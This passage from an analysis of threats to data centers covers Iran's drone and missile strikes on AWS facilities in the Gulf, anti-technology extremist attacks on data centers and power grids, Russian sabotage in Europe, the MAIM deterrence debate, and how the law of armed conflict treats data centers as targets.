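Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, who wrote the RUSI analysis, think it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE data centers. Iran had hit other Gulf targets fairly precisely since the start of the war, and the drones it used are accurate enough to hit something as large as a data center. The analysts also cite the target list that Tasnim published. The Guard told Iranian state media that it had attacked to learn what part the facilities played in supporting enemy forces. Jarnecki and Sylvia do not know whether Iran's leaders or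 a junior commander chose the targets, but they think it makes little difference to the strategy behind such a strike.

The accuracy of the strikes is better evidence that Iran meant to hit the data centers than its statements are, because it made those statements afterward. If the Guard had hit one of America's best-known companies by accident, it would have had good reason to claim it had done so on purpose.

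Some evidence suggests that the data centers were hit by accident. 404 Media reported that Iran was firing at many targets in and around Dubai on March 1, so a drone meant for something else could have come down on a data center. AWS first wrote of "objects" and then of direct strikes, but never said in its notices that anyone had aimed at its buildings. In Bahrain, the drone did not hit the data center. It may have missed, or its operators may have been aiming at what it hit.

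Iran probably aimed at the UAE data centers in March. A stray drone might hit one data center, but drones directly hit two that belonged to the same company and stood in separate zones. The strikes in April and July make it more likely that the March attack was deliberate. They do not prove it, because Iran could have hit the sites by accident and then seen how much attention the damage attracted. It is unclear whether Iran also aimed at the data center in Bahrain that month.

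There is much less doubt about the July strikes, because the Guard announced them, named Amazon as the target, and hit the same Batelco-run site twice in four days.

### What Iran stood to gain

Jarnecki and Sylvia offer three explanations, which can all be true. One is that Iran wanted to do economic and military harm. Gulf governments have spent heavily to attract American technology companies and make their economies less dependent on oil and gas. A burning data center damages their reputation as a safe place to invest, and defending such sites uses up scarce air defence missiles. Targeting an American company also put pressure on the US stock market.

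Another explanation is that Iran hoped to disrupt military computing, or at least find out where it was. The Guard's statement fits this. An attacker could hit a data center and then watch for military systems that slow down or stop, but it would be hard to learn much that way because armed forces rarely announce what has stopped working. RUSI's analysts doubt that Iran counted on any military effect, which is also relevant to whether the strikes were lawful.

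The third explanation is public disruption. Someone who cannot pay for groceries or order a taxi notices the war even if the nearest explosion was many miles away. The March strikes had this effect, whether or not Iran planned it.

Of the three explanations, imposing costs seems to fit the July attack best. AWS had announced in April that its Bahrain region was unavailable, so missiles could not interrupt payments there or stop an army's software, but they could make rebuilding slower and more expensive and warn other companies to stay away. Retaliation also fits, since the Guard presented the April strike as a response to assassinations and the July missiles as a response to the bombing at Darkhovin. But the Guard may not have believed AWS and may have thought the site was still helping American intelligence.

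### Investors and Gulf governments

If Iran wanted to frighten investors, the clearest sign of success is OpenAI's unsigned lease in the UAE. In May 2025 the UAE announced that OpenAI would take space in a planned 5-gigawatt data center complex, and OpenAI was expected to use about one gigawatt. By September 2026 OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The article treats this as a serious setback for the UAE, which has spent years trying to become a world leader in computing and lobbied American officials for permission to buy AI chips.

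The war cannot have caused the whole delay, because about nine months passed between the announcement and the first strikes on Iran. Large leases often take a long time to negotiate. But a tenant that was already hesitating now has a strong reason to wait, particularly since Iran has threatened the project by name.

Amazon has not given up on the UAE, where it is replacing its damaged equipment, and the strikes have not visibly slowed its spending elsewhere. Haranas reports that the company plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and that it announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September notices. AWS had its highest quarterly revenue yet in the second quarter, $42.2 billion, although its Bahrain region was down throughout. The two Gulf regions are a small part of AWS's business, and losing a major cloud region matters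 much more to Bahrain and the UAE.

The UAE government is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. That suggests it still intends to host large amounts of computing but wants to do so more safely. Jarnecki and Sylvia argue that the Gulf still has its main attractions for data center companies after the strikes: cheap energy, money from state investment funds, and a position between Europe and Asia. Companies now have to weigh those advantages against a risk they could treat as remote when AWS opened in Bahrain in 2019. The June ceasefire lasted about three weeks, and a company that builds in the Gulf has to consider what would happen to its site if the next one failed too.

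## What have attackers without a state behind them done so far?

No attacker without a state behind it has done anything close to what Iran did in the Gulf. In September 2025, the risk intelligence company RANE (2025) identified only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on data centers and other AI infrastructure. The list has since grown but is still short, and many of the incidents damaged power lines or homes rather than data centers. Some attackers published long statements explaining why they acted, but motives are often hard to establish, and in some cases investigators have not said what the attacker wanted.

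### Attacks on data centers

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan who planned to blow up an AWS data center in Virginia. Prosecutors said he believed the site served the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies, and that destroying it would knock out about 70 percent of the internet. He hoped the government would react so harshly that Americans would turn against it. A member of the public had reported his posts on a militia forum, and the supplier he approached for explosives was working undercover for the FBI. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in federal prison.

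Pendley was badly wrong about the internet, most of which kept working even during the AWS outage of October 2025. His quarrel was with the federal government, and he chose a data center because of the agencies he thought were inside it, so his plot is also a poor example of hostility to technology.

The fire that disrupted the public most had even less to do with technology. In September 2025, demonstrators in Nepal burned the Satungal data center in Kathmandu, which disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025). Young Nepalis were protesting against corruption, inequality and unemployment, and crowds burned the parliament building in the same week. The data center did not specialise in AI. The Soufan Center attributes the fire to demonstrators, not to any particular group, and warns that data centers could become symbolic targets if people come to blame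 AI for unemployment and inequality. That may happen, but the crowd in Kathmandu was angry with its government, not with AI. For operators, the fire mainly shows that any important building can be attacked when public order collapses.

The clearest case of an attack on an AI site came in November 2025, when an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus in Meudon, near Paris. The site belonged to Equinix, which rents out data center space to other businesses. In a statement, the cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. According to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), the accusation rests on the cell's belief that Equinix works with companies that develop AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza. Lubrano reports no arrests and gives no figure for the damage.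 A fire at an unfinished data center can delay its opening and cost its owner money, but there is no customer data to destroy or service to interrupt.

Protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in September 2026 and left graffiti urging people to burn data centers (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). Similar calls are common online. In a May brief, The Soufan Center (2026) reported that sabotage of planned or working data centers was the most common threat in its survey of online hostility to AI. Very few of the people who post such calls and threats seem to have tried to carry them out.

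### Attacks on the power supply

Anarchists in Europe have attacked power lines more often than data centers. The best-known network is the German Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), which Lubrano blames for at least 13 attacks on railways, power lines and other infrastructure since 2011. In 2024 it stopped production at Tesla's factory in Grünheide, outside Berlin, for several days. Tesla estimated its losses at several hundred million euros.

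In January 2026 the group claimed responsibility for an attack on power cables in Berlin that cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and the data centers whose demand for electricity is growing because of AI. The attack was one of several in which anarchists cut the electricity to a whole district to disrupt a few companies or institutions.

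| Date | Target | Effect | Reason the attackers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Power supply in Grenoble, France | Outages for thousands of people and hundreds of businesses | Two local makers of semiconductors and electronic components, which they accused of helping to police and enslave people |
| 2025 | Substation and pylons near Cannes, France, during the film festival | About 160,000 homes affected | The festival, and technology factories in the area |
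| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power | Fossil fuels and the electricity demand of AI data centers |
| April 2026 | Electrical facilities near Bourges, France | No outage reported | Arms factories that the facilities supply |

These figures come from Lubrano, who mentions no arrests for the four attacks. He also describes a 2025 attack on pylons that supplied the Adlershof technology park in Berlin. The attack left tens of thousands of households without power for days and caused tens of millions of euros in damage.

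Of these attackers, only the Vulkangruppe named data centers as a reason. Cutting power was an odd way to harm them, because data centers have backup power and most homes do not. Lubrano does not report that any data center in Berlin stopped working. The people who lost heating and light in January were mostly residents with no connection to AI, and some of them may have shared the group's worries about it.

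Attacks on electrical substations in the United States began well before the AI boom. Utilities use substations to change the voltage of electricity on its way to customers. In April 2013, someone shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility avoided a large blackout by rerouting power, but the repairs cost more than $15 million. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without electricity, some of them for days. Prosecutors had not charged anyone two years after each shooting.

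On Christmas Day, three weeks after the Moore County shooting, someone did at least $3 million in damage to four substations in Washington state and cut off power to more than 15,000 people. Prosecutors charged two men who they said wanted the power off so they could break into a business and steal money, according to Security Management's *Substation Attacks Heighten Scrutiny for U.S. Electric Grid Risks*.

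A more recent case in Nevada looks political but is hard to classify. On February 19, 2026, a 23-year-old man from New York state died in an apparent attempt to damage a substation near Boulder City that belongs to the Los Angeles water and power utility. He had sent a relative a farewell text in which he called himself a terrorist, according to a presentation by the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department. The text suggests that he saw the attack as part of some cause. Five days after the attack, the police and the FBI were still trying to work out his motive, RTO Insider reported in *Police, FBI Seeking Motive in Nevada Grid Attack* (2026).

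### The explosion in Mesa

The same caution applies to an explosion on June 21, 2026, at a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. Police first said that officers responding to a welfare check had found a suspect electrocuted inside the substation (Weiss, 2026, *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*). By November, a grand jury had indicted a 23-year-old man after authorities said he had caused an explosion and fire while trying to place an explosive device on the equipment (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*).

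*Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) is the fullest account of the case. The damage came to nearly $148,000. The man was burned and called 911 himself. He faces five felony charges: arson, burglary, criminal damage and two counts of misconduct involving weapons. He is in custody on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on March 10, 2027.

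None of the five charges is for terrorism. Rossmann reports no alleged motive and mentions the data center only as a customer of the substation. The case shows that an attack on a substation can threaten a data center's power supply. Prosecutors may say more at the trial, but so far the case is not evidence that anyone wanted to attack a data center. As more data centers open, more substations will supply one, so more ordinary substation crime will seem connected to AI.

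### Violence against people

The note left in Indianapolis is much better evidence of a motive. On April 6, 2026, a gunman fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a data center in his district. The Counter Extremism Project reports that investigators found a note there reading "No Data Centers". Anyone can write a note, so it doesn't prove the motive, but it fits a local dispute and Gibson's part in it.

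Four days later a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a suspect within hours, allegedly as he was trying to break into the company's headquarters, and federal charges against him are pending. According to Lubrano, he was reportedly carrying a manifesto on the danger that AI poses to human existence, and had earlier called for attacks on technology executives like the 2024 killing of the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The two April attacks have little in common except their timing, since the Indianapolis note was about a building in one neighbourhood rather than the survival of humanity.

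Some accounts of a third American case tie it more closely to data centers than an affidavit in the case does. In June 2026 the authorities foiled a plot to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House, allegedly to kill senior government officials. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* lists data centers among the accused group's grievances, and the Soufan Center (2026) wrote in July that concerns about data centers' water use were part of the motive. But according to the affidavit, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, one suspect had recently been in contact with another group, which was "ultra-religious and anti-government" and worried, among other things, about data centers taking local water. On that evidence, the plot is at most a marginal part of this record.

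Threats can do harm even if nobody acts on them. In May 2026 the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a company was building a disputed data center, announced her resignation, citing death threats, according to The Soufan Center.

Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on April 3 on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts. Lubrano reports that the man ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, allegedly used it to promote violence, and wanted to destroy modern technological society. He allegedly took as his model Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and the mid-1990s.

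### The strands of anti-technology extremism

Kaczynski, a former mathematician, believed that modern technology was destroying human freedom and nature, and that people had to bring the whole system down because they could not reform it. Lubrano, who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, compares Kaczynski's place in the movement to Marx's in communism, according to the Emirati newspaper The National (2026). People with very different politics admire Kaczynski.

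HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* divides these extremists into three strands. Eco-radicals oppose technology mainly because of what it does to nature, and many care just as much about animal abuse or patriarchy. Their movement was strongest in the United States in the 1990s. It shrank after the September 11, 2001, attacks, when the government cracked down on domestic terrorism, and began to revive in the early 2010s.

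Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a tool of the state and of a wealthy technical elite, and some say it is turning society into a prison. This helps explain why the cell in Meudon wrote about surveillance and war after setting fire to a data center construction site. Anarchists also sabotaged high-speed railways during the 2024 Paris and 2026 Milan-Cortina Olympics, and in their statements they complained about policing in similar terms. The Paris attack disrupted the journeys of about 800,000 passengers.

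Eco-fascists are far-right and combine the defence of nature with racism or extreme nationalism. Lubrano links the far right to attacks on 5G masts and other communications equipment in Canada, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. He also describes a separate network, the Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, which killed a nanotechnology researcher in Mexico in 2011 and sent a parcel bomb to the head of a Chilean mining company in 2017. It claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined.

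Lubrano argues that these groups attack scientists and executives to set an example for others to copy, and attack infrastructure to make the technological system fail. This matters for security because a company might protect its buildings well and leave its staff exposed. But the distinction fits organised militants better than some of the Americans described above. The Indianapolis gunman may only have wanted to frighten one councillor over one project, and Lubrano notes that neither that attack nor the one on Altman's home had ties to a particular ideology or network.

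### Is this one phenomenon?

Lubrano does not think anyone is directing these attacks. He finds some coordination, but mostly scattered lone attackers and small cells who have come to choose similar targets. He still thinks it would be a mistake to treat the attacks as isolated, because the attackers share ideas about technology and learn from one another's examples.

The spring 2025 campaign against Tesla is his best evidence that people can choose the same target without belonging to the same organisation. A call on anarchist blogs led to attacks on dealerships in cities including Toulouse, Rome and Berlin. Large lawful protests against Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, took place at the same time, and it was sometimes hard to tell which movement an attack came from.

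Other parts of his case are less convincing. A researcher who collects attacks on technology will find that they all target technology, even if the attackers had little else in common. The statement from Meudon was largely about Gaza and borders, and the one from Bourges was about arms factories. Both attacks might have happened without any AI boom, perhaps against different buildings. The Counter Extremism Project is more cautious, saying that the two April attacks in the United States do not by themselves establish a unified movement.

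Lubrano also writes of "an ongoing escalation", and he returned to the theme a month later in *A Silent Escalation* (2026). This claim is difficult to test because, as he acknowledges, no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, and existing databases may file such attacks under labels like "left-wing" or "anarchist". He wants researchers to reclassify them. This would be worth doing, but it would raise the count for every past year as well as for 2026, so a higher total would not show that the violence is increasing. Researchers would also need a rule for cases like Mesa, where the only evidence of motive is the technological target.

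Part of the problem is that different offices handle different attacks. Russell Lundberg points out in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that local police treat a shooting like the one in Indianapolis as an isolated crime, while federal prosecutors decide what to do about an attack like the one on Altman. He wants these offices to recognise that the incidents may be related, but he does not want a new agency. He sees local violence around particular projects as the immediate risk.

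In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (October 2026), Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the record of anti-AI violence alongside how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past. This history is useful because a handful of attacks can be the start of a lasting cause or lead to nothing, and the attacks alone may look much the same either way.

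Any count also depends heavily on the definition. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* defined terrorism as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by non-state actors who seek political goals through a broad psychological effect. By that definition, it found 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between January 1994 and early July 2025, or about 24 a year. The Indianapolis shooting would probably qualify if the note was genuine. The Washington state burglaries would not, and nobody can yet classify the Mesa explosion.

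*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, counted 74 incidents in 2025. These were 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots, with 50 people killed and 162 injured. ISD reported a 27 percent rise over 2024, but its total is higher than the CSIS average partly because it includes violence from personal grievances and online radicalisation. By either measure, attacks over AI or data centers are so far a small part of American political violence.

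### Scale, skill and harm

The attackers' skill varies widely. Pendley sought help from strangers and ended up in contact with the FBI. The man in Nevada died, and the Mesa suspect injured himself and had to call for help. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home was in custody within hours. These people were dangerous, but most of them knew little about how to do lasting damage or avoid arrest. However, police are more likely to identify careless attackers, so non-state attackers as a whole may seem less capable than they are.

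The Vulkangruppe is the main reason not to dismiss attackers without a state behind them. It has been active for about fifteen years, and in Grünheide and Berlin it caused far greater losses than its apparent size would suggest. But it has mostly attacked infrastructure that runs long distances through open country and city streets, where nobody can guard all of it. That experience would be of limited use against a data center with guards, fences and spare equipment, though it would help more against the power lines outside.

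The physical harm so far has been mostly to property. Lubrano reports no deaths in Meudon, Berlin or Indianapolis, or in the attack on Altman's home, and notes that left-wing and anarchist attacks in Europe seldom cause casualties, although they made up 36 percent of all terrorist attacks there in 2025 by Europol's count. Still, the firebomb and the 13 bullets could easily have killed someone, and a long blackout endangers anyone who relies on medical equipment at home. Non-state attackers have interrupted services and delayed construction, but there is no public account of customers permanently losing data in these incidents, as happened in the Gulf.

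## When might a hostile state strike a data center, and would it be lawful?

A state can do far more damage than an arson cell, but it has more to lose, because its victim may be able to retaliate. Its reasons for attacking a data center, and the law that applies, would differ in a war, in a campaign of deniable sabotage, and in a race with another country to build powerful AI. The law of armed conflict applies once states are fighting each other, but if a foreign intelligence service pays someone to set fire to a warehouse, police treat the fire as a crime.

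### Open war

Vogt and Kollars argue in a Modern War Institute article that armies will attack, defend or try to seize the largest AI campuses, because these concentrate so much economic and military value in a few fixed places. One campus planned in Texas would draw 11 gigawatts, roughly ten times as much as the computers at the largest existing site. They consider the United States and China fairly safe, since most of those countries' data centers are at home, where only a very aggressive enemy would strike. Smaller countries that host foreign companies' computing are more exposed.

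High costs limit data center construction in much of Europe, so companies are building in Norway, Sweden and Finland. Vogt and Kollars expect Russia to threaten these northern sites mainly through grey-zone attacks, though they think it might attack or seize AI data centers outright in a larger war with NATO. Most analysts expect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to aim for the major ports or the area around Taipei, in the north, but new data centers and undersea cables are being built in the south. China might also aim to capture them, which would give Taiwan's defenders another area to cover.

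American and Chinese companies have both invested heavily in data centers in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. Vogt and Kollars find a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine. They think that in a regional war, China might use diplomatic pressure to shut American companies out of their data centers there, or try to restrict the flow of data to Singapore, which provides logistical support to the US military.

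Vogt and Kollars do not estimate how likely any of this is. Seizure seems the least convincing part. Unlike a captured port, which an army can use almost at once, a captured data center needs its operator's software and passwords, steady power and foreign spare parts, and a retreating owner can erase the machines. China also has much stronger reasons than computing to invade Taiwan or to leave it alone. Pressure on Malaysia is easier to imagine because it would take so little effort, though it would not be a physical attack.

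There is little evidence from real wars beyond the Amazon strikes. Vogt and Kollars report that an attack about a month later damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. RUSI's analysts mention that the United States and Israel attacked Iran's digital infrastructure, physically and by hacking, but they don't name any sites.

In Ukraine's war with Russia, the best-known attacks on data centers were hacks. In April 2024, Ukrainian hackers and the country's security service took down OwenCloud, a Russian data center, and destroyed 300 terabytes of data, according to press reports cited by Rough (2025) in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*. Its users included oil, aerospace and telecommunications companies and the Russian military. The hack was a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks, especially one on Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. Rough warned in September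 2025 that physical attacks might follow. Until then, states may have seen little need for them because they could destroy data by hacking. A missile makes more sense for a state that cannot break in electronically, or that wants the damage to be visible and slow to repair.

An army that uses cloud computing may have software running in a neutral country, and its enemy might conclude that it has to strike there. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that such strikes could widen a conflict.

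### Sabotage below the level of war

In March 2024, arsonists set fire to a warehouse in east London that stored equipment for Ukraine. About half an hour later, Dylan Earl, the British man who had organised the attack, received a message in Russian that said "Excellent." The British authorities say his Russian handler sent it. A court later convicted three other men of arson, according to the Associated Press' *Russian sabotage push escalating in Europe*, and prosecutors said Russian intelligence was behind the plot.

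Officials have linked many similar incidents to Russia. In 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire at DHL warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain. In October 2025, Poland and Romania said they had stopped a plot to send more such parcels through a Ukrainian courier company, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. Reporters at VSquare traced the 2024 parcels to organisers in Russia and described fires at a Warsaw shopping center, a construction warehouse and a hypermarket. Daily Sabah reported that officials blamed a man for an attack on a Polish railway that carries supplies to Ukraine, and that Ukraine's security service said he worked for a Russian military intelligence officer. Russia denies involvement in the sabotage.

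Russia now relies mostly on hired outsiders. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly cited in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026). *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (Lanchès and Rekawek, 2026) describes "disposable" agents, whose arrest does Russia little harm.

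Counts of these attacks differ on the trend. CSIS figures show arson and serious sabotage tripling in 2024, according to The Geopost's *How Russia is waging a silent sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026). S&P Global (2025) found a decline in 2025, which it expected to be temporary. In November 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies reported a 16 percent rise over the past year, while Dragonfly reported 62 percent. Dragonfly's figure also includes espionage and assassination attempts. The campaign appears to be continuing, but estimates of its size vary by source.

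None of these accounts names a data center among the targets. The institute's report says operatives increasingly aim at railways, energy networks and defence companies (*Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns*, The News International, 2026). The nearest cases involve undersea cables and power supplies, which data centers depend on. Undersea cables in the Baltic were cut in 2023 and 2024, and Rough notes that suspicion fell on Russian and possibly Chinese ships. In July 2026 the European Union and Britain blamed a unit of Russia's security service for a decade of hacking that included a foiled winter plot to cut power to 500,000 people, according to *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026).

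That leaves open whether anyone has tried. A company might not publicise a small fire, and police may take years to connect it to a foreign government. Data centers also fit Russia's apparent choice of targets better than one would expect from the known attacks. On November 24, 2026, Britain's defence ministry and its domestic security service, MI5, warned companies that support Ukraine's armed forces of a greater risk of Russian sabotage. A cloud company that runs Ukrainian military software supports those forces, just as a company that stores their equipment does.

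### Sabotage as deterrence in an AI race

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They proposed that rival powers deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

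According to this argument, a country with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons quickly enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps even to disable their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. So they would probably sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have good reason not to begin. Hendrycks and his colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

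Sabotage would escalate gradually. A rival might begin with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack the data centers only if those failed. It could then widen hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other government a chance to stop its project. MAIM would stop a project before it finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

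Critics doubt that governments could agree on when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, unlike an unmistakable nuclear launch, AI improves gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence without taking any single step that seemed worth a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the reasoning is also circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government can hardly tell when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that a country might mistake ordinary activity for a bid for dominance and attack.

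Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable red line, because most forecasts expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested where that threshold lies. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but a government would still have to recognise recursion in another country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents may already be producing an early form of recursion. If so, there is no particular day on which a country crosses the line.

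Another objection is that attacks on data centers might not stop an AI project, because developers can rebuild, move their work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that more efficient methods will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary for advancing frontier AI.

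Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide or bury. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it only delays a determined rival, because a delay leaves more time for negotiation and protecting a project diverts money from research. But a government that believed it was close to permanent security might accept a delay and carry on. Settling for delay therefore removes much of the proposal's appeal, which was the expectation that no government would try.

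The most serious objection is that an attack could start a nuclear war. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile fired at an American data center would be even more provocative. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats a warning from earlier RAND work that the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed steps, open communication and inspections would reduce them.

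Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly, they think a government might take risks comparable to those of the Cuban missile crisis. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also think war is unlikely. They think a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

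The two sides would give designers of AI campuses opposite advice. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, and to exchange formal promises with China not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a project became almost immune to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

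No government has adopted MAIM as policy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), no US office is responsible for working out how to deter attacks on AI assets.

A state could also use an airstrike to enforce an international treaty halting frontier AI development, though no such treaty exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Abecassis's institute, called for such a halt in 2023 and wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if someone outside the agreement defied it.

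### When is a data center a lawful target?

Suppose a data center has 3,000 customers. One is an air force, which uses it to run software that finds targets in drone footage. The others include a hospital, a bank and many shops. The air force's country is at war, and the enemy wants to bomb the building.

The law allows attacks only on military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the rule binds them as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

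The air force's software meets both conditions. Park rangers' personnel records would not, because they contribute nothing to the fighting. A contract between the air force and the cloud company is not enough either, because the building itself must be doing the military work or be about to. An enemy that is unsure must presume the building is civilian and may not attack it just to find out what is inside. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked for that reason in March.

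Once the building qualifies, the whole of it becomes a lawful target, even though 2,999 of its customers are civilian. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that the term "dual-use" has no legal force here, because an object is either civilian or a military objective. Two further rules still protect the other customers. The attack must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The first rule forbids only excessive harm, so it is looser than the test RUSI's analysts describe, in which the military benefit has to exceed the harm.

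Governments disagree about whether to count damage to civilian servers that share a building with a military target. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single target, so they would not count damage to a hospital's servers in a data center that an air force also uses. The British, Australian, New Zealand and Danish military manuals also reflect this approach, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count that damage, and would also expect the attacker to consider a less destructive method, such as a cyberattack that cut off only the air force. The same bombing could therefore be lawful under the American reading and unlawful under the ICRC's.

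A patient might die because a strike on a data center kept a hospital from opening a file. Just Security's lawyers say that, on either view, the attacker must weigh such a death if it could have foreseen it. The Lieber Institute describes the American approach more narrowly, as leaving out harm that comes from ending the civilian use of the target itself, so it is not entirely clear whether the patient's death would count under that approach. Inconvenience, such as a day without online banking, does not count. Cloud companies keep their customer lists private, so the attacker may not know that the hospital uses the data center. This secrecy protects customers from spies, but it may also reduce the harm an attacker has to take into account.

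The enemy's gain from an attack also depends on the air force's backups. If the air force could restart its software elsewhere in a few minutes, bombing this building would gain the enemy very little, and severe harm to civilians would be more likely to be excessive. The advantage might be large if the building held the only chips that could run the software. UNIDIR maintains that backups do not affect whether there is a definite advantage. Just Security's lawyers agree that a backed-up site can still be a military objective, but say backups reduce the weight of the advantage.

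The technicians are civilians, and the enemy may not target them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. According to UNIDIR, it is an open question whether keeping a shared data center running could ever count as taking a direct part.

Just Security's lawyers do not conclude whether the March strikes were lawful, because nobody has shown publicly whether armed forces were using the buildings. They think the US military probably was not using them for its most sensitive work, since its rules normally require such data to be kept in the United States or on its own bases. The strikes were unlawful if no military was using the buildings or was almost certain to use them. The July missile strikes look harder to justify legally, because Amazon's Bahrain region was already out of service and Iran would need evidence that a military was still using the sites or soon would.

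An attack to stop a rival's AI project would face the same test. Hendrycks and Khoja say a bid for AI dominance could be considered an act of war and describe sabotage as self-defence. Their argument concerns whether a country may use force at all, which falls under a separate body of law. Even a country acting in self-defence may bomb only military objectives. A commercial company training a model that might one day have military uses would probably not qualify, because the contribution to military action has to be real, not speculative.

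Past wars give data center operators little reason to count on an attacker's restraint. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin trace the growth of attacks on infrastructure used by both civilians and militaries back to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity system and bridges. They argue that American practice matters especially because it shapes the law other countries follow.

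### Is data a protected object?

The rules protect civilian "objects", and governments disagree about whether data is one. UNIDIR (2026) divides their positions into restrictive and expansive readings. On a restrictive reading, only physical things are objects, so a server counts but the records on it do not. On an expansive reading, the records are protected too.

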